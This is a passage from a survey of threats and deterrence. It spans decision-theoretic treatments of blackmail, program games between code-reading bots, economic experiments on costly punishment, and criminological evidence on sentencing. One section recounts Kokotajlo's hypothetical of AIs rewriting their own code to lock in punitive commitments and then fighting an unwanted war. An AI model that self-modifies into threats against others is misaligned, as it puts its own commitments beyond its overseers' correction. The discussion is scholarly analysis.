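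MacAskill also doubts that the theory has definite implications. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 and the English tend to take it. Since she is not modelling anyone's reasoning, a functional agent would presumably treat her prediction as a mere correlation and take the $1,000. By the same argument, it would pay a blackmailer who chose victims by nationality. Even when someone does model the agent, MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about whether the model and the agent carry out the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours has none. Whether it performs the same calculation depends on what the sign means there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a general method for determining what depends on an agent's decision procedure, and regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

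MacAskill would instead assess people and acts separately, both by their effects. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, even if refusing is wrong on a particular occasion. Lewis thought much the same about nuclear retaliation.

### The race to commit

When both sides can choose policies, each wants the other to adapt. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push agents into binding themselves too soon. He means agents that care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how they came to face their options. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they fear for their reputation. In a game of chicken between two such drivers, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

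An agent gives way to the commitments it learns about before making its own, so committing "first" need not mean committing earlier in time. A target that studies the threatener before settling its own policy will discover that the threatener's policy is to punish, and will obey, even if the threatener adopted that policy only yesterday. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks too hard about the other, even though that is when it knows least about what it is committing to.

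Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their resolutions commit them to a war that neither wanted.

The obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early affects them before they are wise enough to avoid it. Another objection is that damaging fights are rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and adds that he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he could not commit to it.

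The race also loses its appeal if enough opponents are stubborn, because a commitment to punish them brings only losses.

Making commitments easier does not remove the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that tools that make promises credible may also make threats credible. For instance, ransomware would work better if the hacker could make a binding commitment to restore the victim's data after payment. In Myerson's terms, this would solve the extortionist's problem of restraint.

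### Programs that read each other's code

Prediction is easiest to study when each player can inspect the other's decision procedure. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's code before acting. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither has a reason to switch because CliqueBot defects against any other program. The condition is essential because, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in this game. But CliqueBot is fragile, since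 a single extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect.

FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. Each FairBot can prove this conditional, so by the theorem the statement is provable, and both cooperate.

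By the same theorem, a rule meant to be defensive can turn out to be hostile. In 2022, Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. This looks like a way to avoid exploitation, and they believed the program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that, given enough room to search for proofs, the program defects against every opponent. The statement it tries to prove amounts to "either I defect or you defect". If it found a proof, it would defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so the program finds it and defects. Someone who writes a policy of retaliating only against bullies could make the same kind of mistake.

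Letting programs read each other's code does not determine which side gives way to a threat. In one program equilibrium of the worked example, the threatener's program punishes every offence, and the target's program offends only if it reads that it will go unpunished. In another, the target's program always offends and the threatener's program never punishes. Tennenholtz proved that, in two-player games, programs can support any outcome of the players' independent choices that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Here that means at least −6 for the threatener and 0 for the target, which allows both successful deterrence and successful refusal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues for the claim that the ability to simulate other players can make things worse by enabling new threats.

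Programs may still be able to avoid the worst outcome by renegotiating when their original plans would leave both sides worse off than necessary. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can then secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the worked example, the threatener would get at least −6 and the target at least 0, instead of −9 and −6. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than these minimums. Renegotiation limits the harm when a punishing policy meets a refusing one, but does not stop the threatener from getting its way.

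A target could also try to redirect the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, a 2026 paper, is about agents that treat a harmless event as if it were a real loss, so that a threatener has reason to threaten that event instead. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, nobody suffers. But the threatener has to believe that the agent will respond to threats of the harmless event.

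Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture, but do not prove, that functional agents resist extortion in general. They argue from examples and report that they have not been able to construct a fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer has no policy of her own to defend, so the case stipulates that she adapts to the victim's policy. Some more recent formal work also stipulates who adapts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is unreliable, but that predictor follows a fixed rule. An extortionist who also chose a policy, and expected the target to work it out, might punish refusals for the same reason that the target refuses.

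## Laboratory experiments on punishers and on the people they threaten

Decision theorists can stipulate how a threatener chooses, but the target of a real threat has to guess whether the threatener would punish with nothing to gain. Since the 1980s, experimenters have used small amounts of money to test whether people will pay to punish in that situation. They let one player treat another badly, then let the victim pay to reduce the offender's earnings, and try to make sure that the victim cannot profit from doing so. They have also tested whether players behave better under threat of punishment.

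### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, which the German economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Backward induction predicts that the second player will accept any amount above zero, so the first will offer as little as possible. A second player who refuses 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the first of 8. If the two are strangers who play once and anonymously, the second player gets nothing in return.

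Yet Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that 60 to 70 percent of their players turned down unfair offers in the standard game. The refusal rate for all offers is much lower. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and two colleagues put it at 16 percent, with an average offer of 40 percent of the money. The difference could be explained if most proposers avoid low offers because they expect them to be refused. Fear of refusal does not explain all their generosity, though. In the dictator game, where the other player has no say, people still give away about 28 percent on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel.

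A refusal is ambiguous evidence of retribution, because it also lets a player show the proposer that the offer was unacceptable, which may teach him to treat the next person better. Yamagishi and colleagues therefore tried versions of the game in which a player who refused gave up his own share but left the proposer's untouched. Between 30 and 40 percent still refused unfair offers, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. Some refusals in the ordinary game may come from the same wounded pride rather than a wish to see the proposer suffer.

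### Punishing someone who will not find out

To isolate retribution, an experimenter needs a punishment that harms the offender but that nobody can learn from. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) came close to achieving this in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, with 132 people from Boston-area universities.

Subjects played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. A token was worth three cents, and subjects earned $23.33 on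 average, including $10 for turning up.

In two sessions, players learned after each round how much punishment they had received. In the other four, they learned this only after ten rounds. If people punish to make offenders behave better in the next few rounds, for their own benefit or other people's, they should punish less when the offender will find out too late to change.

The share of players who punished somebody in a given round was about 13 percentage points higher when the news came late. In each set of ten rounds with late news, at least 85 percent of the punishments fell on someone who had contributed less than the average of the other group members. Nearly a third of players still punished in the last round.

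Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, in a sense of "enjoy" that includes anger and a desire for retribution. They could not explain the increase in punishment, and it may not be real, since they ran only six sessions and behaviour differed a lot between them. The more reliable result is that delaying the news did not make punishment rarer.

Punishers in this design might still have had one forward-looking motive. The offenders eventually learned that they had been punished, so a punisher might have hoped that they would behave better after leaving the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, addressed this possibility by ensuring that some offenders would never learn that they had been punished.

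Their experiment, in Zurich, used a trust game with three players. The punisher and a bystander could each give 5 Swiss francs (about $5) to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6, and the trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half of it. The punisher could spend up to another 5 francs to reduce the trustee's earnings, and every 10 centimes he spent reduced them by 20. In some games the trustee later received a letter about the punishment. In others nobody told him, and he could not work it out from his payment because he did not know how much he had started with. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this before they began.

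There was also a version in which a computer chose how much the trustee returned. A player who is merely envious or spiteful will punish a rich trustee whoever made the decision, whereas a retributive player has no reason to punish a trustee for what a computer did. Each motive therefore predicts a different pattern:

| Motive | Punishes unfair returns more when the trustee will be told? | When the trustee will never know? | When a computer chose the return? |
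|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Envy or spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 111 punishers, all men with an average age of 23, each played 54 games against different people. They spent more on punishing unfair returns than fair ones even when the trustee would never know. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.74, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large, and it rose to 0.99 when the trustee would be told. When the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of the punisher, the effect size was 0.47 for secret punishment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.70 when the trustee would be told. Secret punishment was also heavier when the trustee had chosen the return himself than when the computer had, so envy and spite cannot explain all of it.

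This is good evidence that some people will pay for retribution alone, but it is less clear how much they will pay. The experimenters paid out only one of the 54 games, chosen at random, so a player who spent all 5 francs on revenge in one game gave up about 9 centimes on average.

Afterwards the punishers rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence spent more when the trustee would be told. But the punishers' ratings for retribution had almost no correlation (0.02) with what they had spent on secret punishment. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people either lack insight into this motive or don't like to admit to it.

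### Sentencing by desert, talking of deterrence

The same gap between words and conduct appears when people sentence imaginary criminals. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, gave Princeton students short descriptions of crimes and asked how severe the punishment should be. They varied details that matter to retributivists, such as the harm done and the offender's reasons, and details that matter for deterrence, such as how hard the crime is to detect and how much publicity the sentence will get. To deter crime, a larger penalty has to offset a lower chance of being caught, so anyone sentencing for deterrence should be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect.

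The first study, with 336 students, varied how blameworthy the crime was by changing either the crime itself (embezzlement or the illegal dumping of toxic waste) or the motive for embezzlement. Greater blameworthiness raised the average sentence from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale and accounted for 26 percent of the variation in sentences. Detection and publicity had no effect. The second study, with 329 students, combined the differences in crime and motive. Students gave three to four weeks in jail to a man who embezzled money to give to underpaid workers abroad, and a year to one who dumped toxic waste for profit. Again it made no difference whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, although the students had noticed which it was.

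Carlsmith and colleagues then explained both theories to 96 of these students and asked them to sentence the offender again under each. When the students sentenced by desert, their average was 3.7, close to the 3.8 of their first, unprompted answers. The average rose to 4.8 when they were asked to think about deterrence, but it rose for every crime, including those that were easy to detect.

A third study, with 351 students, asked about an embezzler the company had not yet caught. The students wanted to spend more on preventing future crimes than on catching this one, which sounds like a concern for deterrence. However, they wanted to spend more on prevention when the embezzler had a worse motive, but not when the crime was hard to detect.

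The effect of seriousness is weaker evidence for retribution than it looks, because a follower of Bentham would also punish worse crimes more severely in order to prevent them. People's indifference to the likelihood of detection is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Similarly, in an earlier experiment reported in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but did not depend on how likely the offender was to reoffend.

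The inconsistency is not confined to Princeton students, who are an unusual group. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) used nationally representative samples and found that people support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject what those laws would require. In an earlier study by Carlsmith, mock jurors mostly sought retribution, whatever they said about deterrence. "People don't seem to know why they punish", he told Science News, in *Why people punish*.

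A threatener's account of its own motives is therefore poor evidence of what it will do. These experiments suggest that many people who would punish out of vengeance sincerely say they punish for the sake of future effects. A target who believed them and expected them to stop once punishment had no further use would often be wrong.

However, these respondents paid nothing to impose the sentences they chose. Their answers show which offenders people think deserve punishment, but the experiments with money better show whether anyone would accept a loss to punish them.

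### Whether the threat makes people behave

The best-known evidence on people threatened with punishment comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), they reported that players punish free riders heavily even when they gain nothing by it, and more heavily the further the free riders fall below the group's standard. In 2002 they published an experiment with 240 students. It used the public goods game that Fudenberg and Pathak later copied, with groups of four and the same price for punishment, but no two players met more than once. Everyone played six rounds in which they could punish and six in which they could not.

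Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the last of the six rounds about three quarters of players gave 5 units or less out of 20. With punishment, contributions rose, and by the last round more than three quarters gave 15 or more. The change began as soon as players knew that punishment was possible, before anyone had been punished. The threat was credible in practice, even though in theory punishers had no more reason to carry it out than the chain store had in the last town.

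In an ordinary experiment of this kind, though, players may contribute more because they have just been punished or because they fear future punishment, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. Fudenberg and Pathak's delayed sessions separate them, since for ten rounds nobody knew whether anyone had punished them. These players began by contributing about 60 percent of their tokens and stayed between 60 and 65 percent for most of the series. Those who heard about punishment after each round contributed between 35 and 45 percent.

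Players in the delayed sessions, who could not see the punishment, had good reason to fear it. Keeping back ten tokens gained a player 6, but someone who gave ten tokens less than the others in the group could expect to lose about 6.6 to punishment, so free riding left the player slightly worse off. In the ordinary sessions the expected loss was only about 3 tokens, so free riding was profitable. People seem to have guessed roughly right about how strangers would react without any feedback, presumably from what they had learned before they came to the laboratory.

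A threat that is seldom carried out works less well. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, made it uncertain whether a punishment ordered by one player would take effect. When enforcement was unlikely and free riders often escaped, the possibility of punishment did not sustain cooperation. He concludes that punishment must be used to be feared. That fits the Boston results if one distinguishes between using punishment and displaying it, because the hidden punishers in Boston were punishing free riders throughout.

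None of these players could say in advance what they would do. In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) let players announce how much they would punish different levels of contribution. These non-binding threats raised contributions significantly, although they should have had no effect if they were empty talk. The group's earnings, net of losses from punishment, improved only in the later rounds.

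Masclet and colleagues then added a stage in which players could punish someone whose actual punishments differed from the announced ones. Players made milder threats, and contributions and earnings fell back to where they had been without announcements, or lower. Announced threats may have been useful partly because players could exaggerate. Once exaggerating could cost them money, they threatened only what they were ready to carry out, which frightened the others less.

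### A fine that made people less generous

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, found a case in which a threat seemed to do harm. They recruited students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn to play a single game between an investor and a trustee. Each player started with 10 units, worth about 26 euro cents apiece. The investor chose how much to send the trustee and named the sum he would like back. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee then returned as much or as little as he wanted.

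In one condition, the investor could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the investor had asked for. He had to decide at the start whether to make this threat, and the experimenters enforced it at no cost to him. The usual problem of credibility does not arise, because the investor had committed himself and the trustee knew it.

| | Investor sent | Trustee returned | Share of the tripled sum returned | Investor ended with |
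|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available (24 pairs) | 6.5 | 7.8 | 41% | 11.3 |
| Fine threatened (30 pairs) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 30% | 9.2 |
| Fine available, investor waived it (15 pairs) | 8.7 | 12.5 | 48% | 13.8 |

A third of the trustees who faced the fine returned nothing, while every trustee returned something when the investor had waived it. Investors who waived the fine had also sent more, but the difference persists after allowing for this. It was largest when the investor asked for so much that he would end up richer than the trustee. In that case trustees returned 22 percent of the tripled sum under threat and 60 percent without it. For more modest requests the figures were 35 and 43 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

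Fehr and Rockenbach think the legitimacy of the threat explains this. People accept a punishment that protects a group from free riders, but they resent one that somebody uses to get more than his fair share. They would resent an extortionist's threat for the same reason. Someone who only wants the money loses nothing from this resentment if the target still pays, but here many targets did not.

The size of the fine matters too. Investors who threatened the 4-unit fine asked for about 14 units back on average. A selfish trustee would rather pay the fine than return that much, so the threat was too small to deter, even though it was certain to be carried out. It could only offend trustees who might have returned the money out of decency. The experiment does not show whether a 20-unit fine would have offended them just as much but still made them return the money.

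Comparing investors who threatened a fine with those who waived it also makes the option look more harmful than it was. Across all 45 pairs with the option, trustees returned 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 in pairs without it. Investors ended up with slightly less, 10.7 units against 11.3. Having the option made little difference overall, though investors looked greedy if they used it and generous if they visibly declined to.

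Two thirds of investors still chose the fine. They might have misjudged its effect, so Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game again with 50 new pairs, first showing the investors how trustees had behaved with and without the fine. Of these 50 investors, 34 still chose it. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that the investors wanted cheats to suffer, even at some loss to themselves.

### The chain store in the laboratory

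These games have no series of later targets, so they do not test the reputation models. Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested those models in 1994 by having people play Selten's chain store game for real money. Earlier laboratory studies of competing firms had looked for predatory pricing and found almost none.

As in Kreps and Wilson's model, Jung, Kagel and Levin made some chains tough without telling the entrants which ones. As the players gained experience, ordinary chains came to fight early entrants and to give way more often near the end of a series, roughly as the model predicts. People can therefore learn to punish for the sake of their reputation, and to stop when there is no one left to deter.

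This is consistent with the finding that players went on punishing free riders to the last round. Many players punish somebody they think has behaved unfairly, even when they expect no future gain from it. An entrant in the chain store game does nothing wrong by taking a business opportunity, so the chain has little reason to be angry. That leaves only the strategic motive for punishing, which disappears when the theory predicts it will.

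### Why people pay to punish

Psychologists and economists interpret these results differently. One explanation is that people have a taste for retribution and value the offender's loss for its own sake. Another is that they punish to let the offender know he broke a norm. A third is that people punish out of habits or evolved instincts that come from a life in which they usually meet the same people again, even though these serve no purpose in the laboratory.

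Secret punishment counts against the second reading as a complete account, because it sends no message to anyone. But the players in Zurich punished more when the trustee would be told about the punishment. A wish to communicate may explain the difference, but as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge, so may a wish to hurt the trustee's feelings as well as his earnings. They cite earlier evidence that people impose smaller material losses on an offender when they can send him a message.

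The third reading is harder to test. Fudenberg and Pathak argue against a version of it in which players mistake a single encounter for a series. Players should make that mistake less often as it becomes more obvious that punishing can't benefit them, so delaying news of the punishment should have reduced punishment, and it did not. Fudenberg and Pathak admit that the theories make the same predictions if people's tastes and mistakes can change freely between settings. Their evidence also doesn't count against a version in which evolution gave people the anger itself, since an angry person can punish without believing that he will meet the offender again. Frank's theory of emotions as commitments relies on this kind of anger.

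Krasnow et al. (2016) tested this evolutionary version by varying what punishers knew. Punishers who had no information about how an offender would treat them assumed that someone who mistreated others would also mistreat them, and these expectations predicted how they punished. Those who knew how the offender treated them based their punishment on that treatment. Krasnow et al. conclude that the human urge to punish evolved to defend the punisher's own interests. The Zurich results are consistent with this conclusion, because the retributive motive was stronger when the punisher was the victim.

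Retribution and evolved self-defence are compatible explanations, because retribution is what the punisher wants when he punishes, and self-defence is how he came to want it. Either way, his anger may make him punish when it is useless, so a target can decide whether to fear him without knowing why he wants to punish. The motive matters more if the offence harmed somebody else, or if the punisher is a committee rather than one angry person. *Third-Party Punishment* (2014) reports an experiment in which outsiders judged players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Groups of outsiders punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive. Most courts of appeal and all governments decide in groups, so they may not punish for the same reasons as a cheated student.

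### How far the results reach

In 2025, Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and two colleagues reported the largest test of punishment in public goods games, with 360 versions of the game and about 7,100 participants. They varied 14 features, including the number of rounds and whether players could talk to each other. Punishment consistently raised contributions. After subtracting what punishers spent and destroyed, its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss, depending on the version. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered earnings. The threat of punishment thus changes behaviour fairly reliably, but it may well leave a group poorer.

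In a 2011 meta-analysis of rewards and punishments, Daniel Balliet and two colleagues also found that punishment increases cooperation, with an average effect size of 0.7.

Fudenberg and Pathak note that players in Boston, Melbourne and several western European cities mostly punish low contributors, but that players in other parts of the world do not. They cite a 2008 comparison by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, who called the punishment of generous contributors "antisocial". Antisocial punishment raises p₀, the chance of punishment without an offence, so players have less reason to contribute where it is common.

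Most of the subjects were students and most of the sums were small, so retribution usually cost little. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues took the ultimatum game to poor villages in north-eastern India, where they could afford to offer stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, equal to many months' wages. The villagers rejected offers about as often as people elsewhere when the stakes were low, but only one of 24 did so at the highest stake. They may have resented a low offer just as much, but rejecting it now meant giving up far more money.

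The experiments suggest that many people have a retributive motive strong enough to make them punish at a small loss, but not that this motive grows with the size of the loss. A state that considers nuclear retaliation may be risking everything it has left. This seriously limits what laboratory experiments can establish about the threats that trouble theorists.

The experiments on targets have a similar gap. The players stood to lose a few dollars, and no ethics committee would let an experimenter threaten them with prison, let alone death or torture. A much worse penalty may frighten people more, but they may also find it harder to believe anyone would inflict it.

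## Evidence from criminal punishment

Courts threaten people with prison every day, so criminal law offers evidence on penalties that no experimenter could impose. It also presents an ordinary version of the credibility problem. By the time a judge sentences a burglar, the burglary is over, and keeping him in prison is expensive: California spent about $47,000 per prisoner in 2010.

### Officials who punish because it is their job

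Legislators set penalties in advance and leave the punishing to police officers, prosecutors and judges. These officials have a duty to apply the law, and they earn the same whether or not a particular sentence prevents any crime. In the worked example, the threatener loses 3 by punishing, but a judge who sends someone to prison loses nothing, because taxpayers bear the expense. The judge also cannot waive a punishment because it seems pointless. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) explains that the Italian penal code sets a minimum and a maximum sentence for each offence, and that a court must sentence anyone it convicts within that range. The court considers how dangerous the offender is, but even a burglar who will never steal again should get the minimum.

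Delegating punishment to an agent makes a threat credible only if the threatener can't call the agent off, and legislators sometimes can. In 2006 Italy's parliament responded to severe prison overcrowding with a collective pardon that took up to three years off most sentences. The number of prisoners fell overnight from 60,710 to 38,847. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for Open Philanthropy, counts eight mass pardons in Italy between 1962 and 1990. In 1992 a constitutional amendment raised the majority needed for a pardon to two thirds, and pardons became rarer. Politicians also have their careers to consider. Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio (2020), in *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime*, found that voters judged politicians by the observed effects of the 2006 pardon.

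Delegation can also make a threat fail, because any official in the chain may let the offender off. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, whose 1982 book on drink-driving laws Roodman reviews, argued that officials are unlikely to apply penalties they consider extreme. His example was Britain in the late eighteenth century, where courts often passed death sentences but the authorities seldom carried them out.

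Milder penalties can also fall out of use. Probation officers in New Jersey seldom threatened people with jail for not paying court-ordered fines and fees. David Weisburd and two colleagues ran an experiment with 198 people on probation there who could afford to pay. Of those whom officers handled in the usual way, 13 percent eventually paid everything they owed, compared with 39 percent of those who received a formal notice threatening jail. A third group received the notice along with community service and help finding work, and 34 percent of them paid in full, which is not a statistically significant difference from the notice alone. The threat was compellent because it was meant to make people pay, and it worked once they had reason to take it seriously.

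Even a court that always punishes can only punish the people the police bring to it. Italian police found no offender for about 78 percent of the crimes reported in 2006, and in early 2008 about a fifth of Italian criminal trials ended in acquittal. At those rates, even if every suspect stood trial, only about 18 percent of reported crimes would lead to a conviction. The target in the worked example offends unless the chance of punishment is above 40 percent. If the chance were 18 percent, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 22 to deter it. Legislators often lengthen sentences because that is easier than catching more offenders.

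### Separating fear of prison from prison itself

Longer sentences can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because a prisoner cannot burgle houses while he is locked up. Criminologists call this incapacitation. A fall in crime after a tougher law is evidence of deterrence only if incapacitation can't account for it.

Studies of policing also have difficulty separating deterrence from the effect of catching offenders. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examines police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, in which officers spent an average of more than five hours on one stretch of road. Such an operation may scare offenders away, but it may also catch drivers who came to the area to commit crimes. The paper uses records of seized vehicles to partly separate the two effects. Assigning more officers to an operation had no significant direct effect on crime.

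Researchers can separate the effect of the threat from the effect of imprisonment by studying laws that add years to a sentence the offender would have received anyway. Several American states passed such laws for crimes involving guns. Robbers typically served about three years already, so for the first three years the extra time kept almost nobody in prison who would otherwise have been free. Any fall in gun robberies during that period should therefore come from deterrence. The economist David Abrams found in 2012 that gun robberies were about 18 percent lower three years after such laws took effect.

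Roodman is not convinced, because gun assaults barely changed and laws setting minimum sentences had no clear effect on either crime. When he rebuilt the data, fairly modest changes to the method led to very different conclusions.

### A threat attached to a pardon

Under the Italian pardon, if a released prisoner committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it, he would also have to serve the time the pardon had spared him. This condition raised his penalty for reoffending without changing what he could expect if he obeyed the law, as a deterrent threat should.

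The size of the threat depended largely on luck. Suppose two men received the same sentence, but one entered prison a year before the other. When the pardon freed them both, the first had one year left to serve and the second had two. For the next five years, the second man risked an extra year in prison compared with the first for the same new crime.

Drago and colleagues followed 20,950 of these people for seven months, during which 11.5 percent returned to prison. Each extra month of threatened sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points, or about 2 points for an extra year. They estimate an elasticity of −0.74, meaning that offending fell by 0.74 percent for each 1 percent increase in the expected sentence. Over a full year, they estimate an elasticity between −0.43 and −0.47.

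But the man with the extra year of suspended sentence had also spent a year less in prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, the shorter stay alone might explain why he behaved better. Drago and colleagues assume that time served has no effect on reoffending, citing research that found either no effect or a beneficial one. Roodman doubts the main study they rely on and points out that most of the better research finds that longer stays lead to more crime. His best guess is still that deterrence explains much of the Italian result. He adds that a threat to restore someone's own suspended sentence may frighten them more than a general change in the law would.

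The threat had little or no effect on people whose original sentences were longer than 69 months. Drago and colleagues suggest that the more dangerous prisoners were not deterred. Alternatively, an extra year may seem less important to someone who has already faced six.

### Third strikes and eighteenth birthdays

California's three-strikes law of 1994 made a much larger threat. Under the original law, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies ("strikes") would get at least 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared 974 people who had two strikes with 473 who had twice faced charges that could count as strikes but had only one such conviction. They reasoned that the difference often depended on a good witness, a lenient judge or a prosecutor eager to make a deal.

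People with two strikes had about 15 percent fewer arrests per year. In Illinois and New York, which had no three-strikes law, similar groups showed no difference. The threatened sentence was about 22 years, compared with perhaps five without the law, so a fourfold increase in the sentence produced a fairly small reduction in arrests.

Even that may overstate the deterrent effect. Roodman obtained the data and found that the two groups were less alike than they had seemed. Those with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests (7.6 on average, against 8.5) and had been slightly older at their first, so they might have committed fewer crimes anyway. The difference in later arrests was also mostly in drug offences, where they had 31 percent fewer. For the major violent and property crimes that the FBI tracks, the difference was 0.3 percent, though the margin of error was wide.

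Another sudden change in the threat comes at 18, when most American states begin to treat offenders as adults. People change little in the weeks around that birthday, but they face longer sentences after it. Using felony arrests in Florida, Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, estimated that the odds of offending fell by about 2 percent at 18. The margin of error rules out a fall of 11 percent or more.

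The same records show the effect of incapacitation. Roodman reports that among people whose first serious arrest since turning 17 came just before their 18th birthday, 17.9 percent had another within 30 days, compared with 8.4 percent when it came just after. Presumably more of the second group were in custody. An earlier study by the economist Steven Levitt found that young offenders respond to adult penalties at least as much as adults do, but it used statewide totals, where incapacitation and deterrence are hard to tell apart.

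| Change in the threatened sentence | Change in offending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Italy: one more suspended month | 0.16 points lower, from 11.5% | −0.74 over seven months |
| American states: extra years for using a gun | Gun robberies 18% lower after three years | About −0.1 |
| California: from about 5 years to about 22 | Arrests 15% lower per year | −0.12 |
| Florida: adult penalties at 18 | Odds about 2% lower | No stronger than −0.13 |

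Apart from the Italian result, these figures mean that doubling a sentence would reduce offending by less than a tenth. They also come from studies of increases in punishment, so they don't show how much crime there would be with no punishment.

### Why certainty counts for more than severity

In the condition for deterrence, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, as long as the innocent face no risk of punishment. Real offenders do not seem to treat the two alike. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, review two decades of economic research and find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more specifically, in *Deterrence*, that the certainty of being caught is a more effective deterrent than the severity of what follows.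 Tyler ranks the speed of punishment behind certainty and ahead of severity.

The evidence from policing may not show that the threat of later punishment deters crime, because an officer outside a shop can prevent a robbery whether or not the robber is thinking about prison. Still, there are good reasons to expect severity to have less effect than the formula implies.

A longer sentence adds years at the end. Lee and McCrary (2005), in *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, point out that this makes the punishment worse only for people who give enough weight to the future. Suppose someone cares half as much about each year as about the year before. A five-year sentence is then as bad for him as 1.94 years that all count in full, and a 20-year sentence is as bad as 2, so quadrupling the sentence increases the penalty he perceives by about 3 percent. For someone who cares 80 percent as much about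 each successive year, the increase is 47 percent.

Harsher penalties can also make punishment less certain, as the British death sentences did. If a penalty is doubled but officials impose it half as often, the threat is no stronger. Finland raised its maximum sentence for drink-driving from two years to four in 1950, and to eight for fatal accidents in 1957. Ross found no obvious drop in accidents or deaths.

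Finally, people have to guess how likely they are to be caught. Tyler notes in the 2025 edition of his review that the perceived risk often differs greatly from the real one and influences behaviour more. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven. Ross thought that the publicity had made drivers overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned how low it was.

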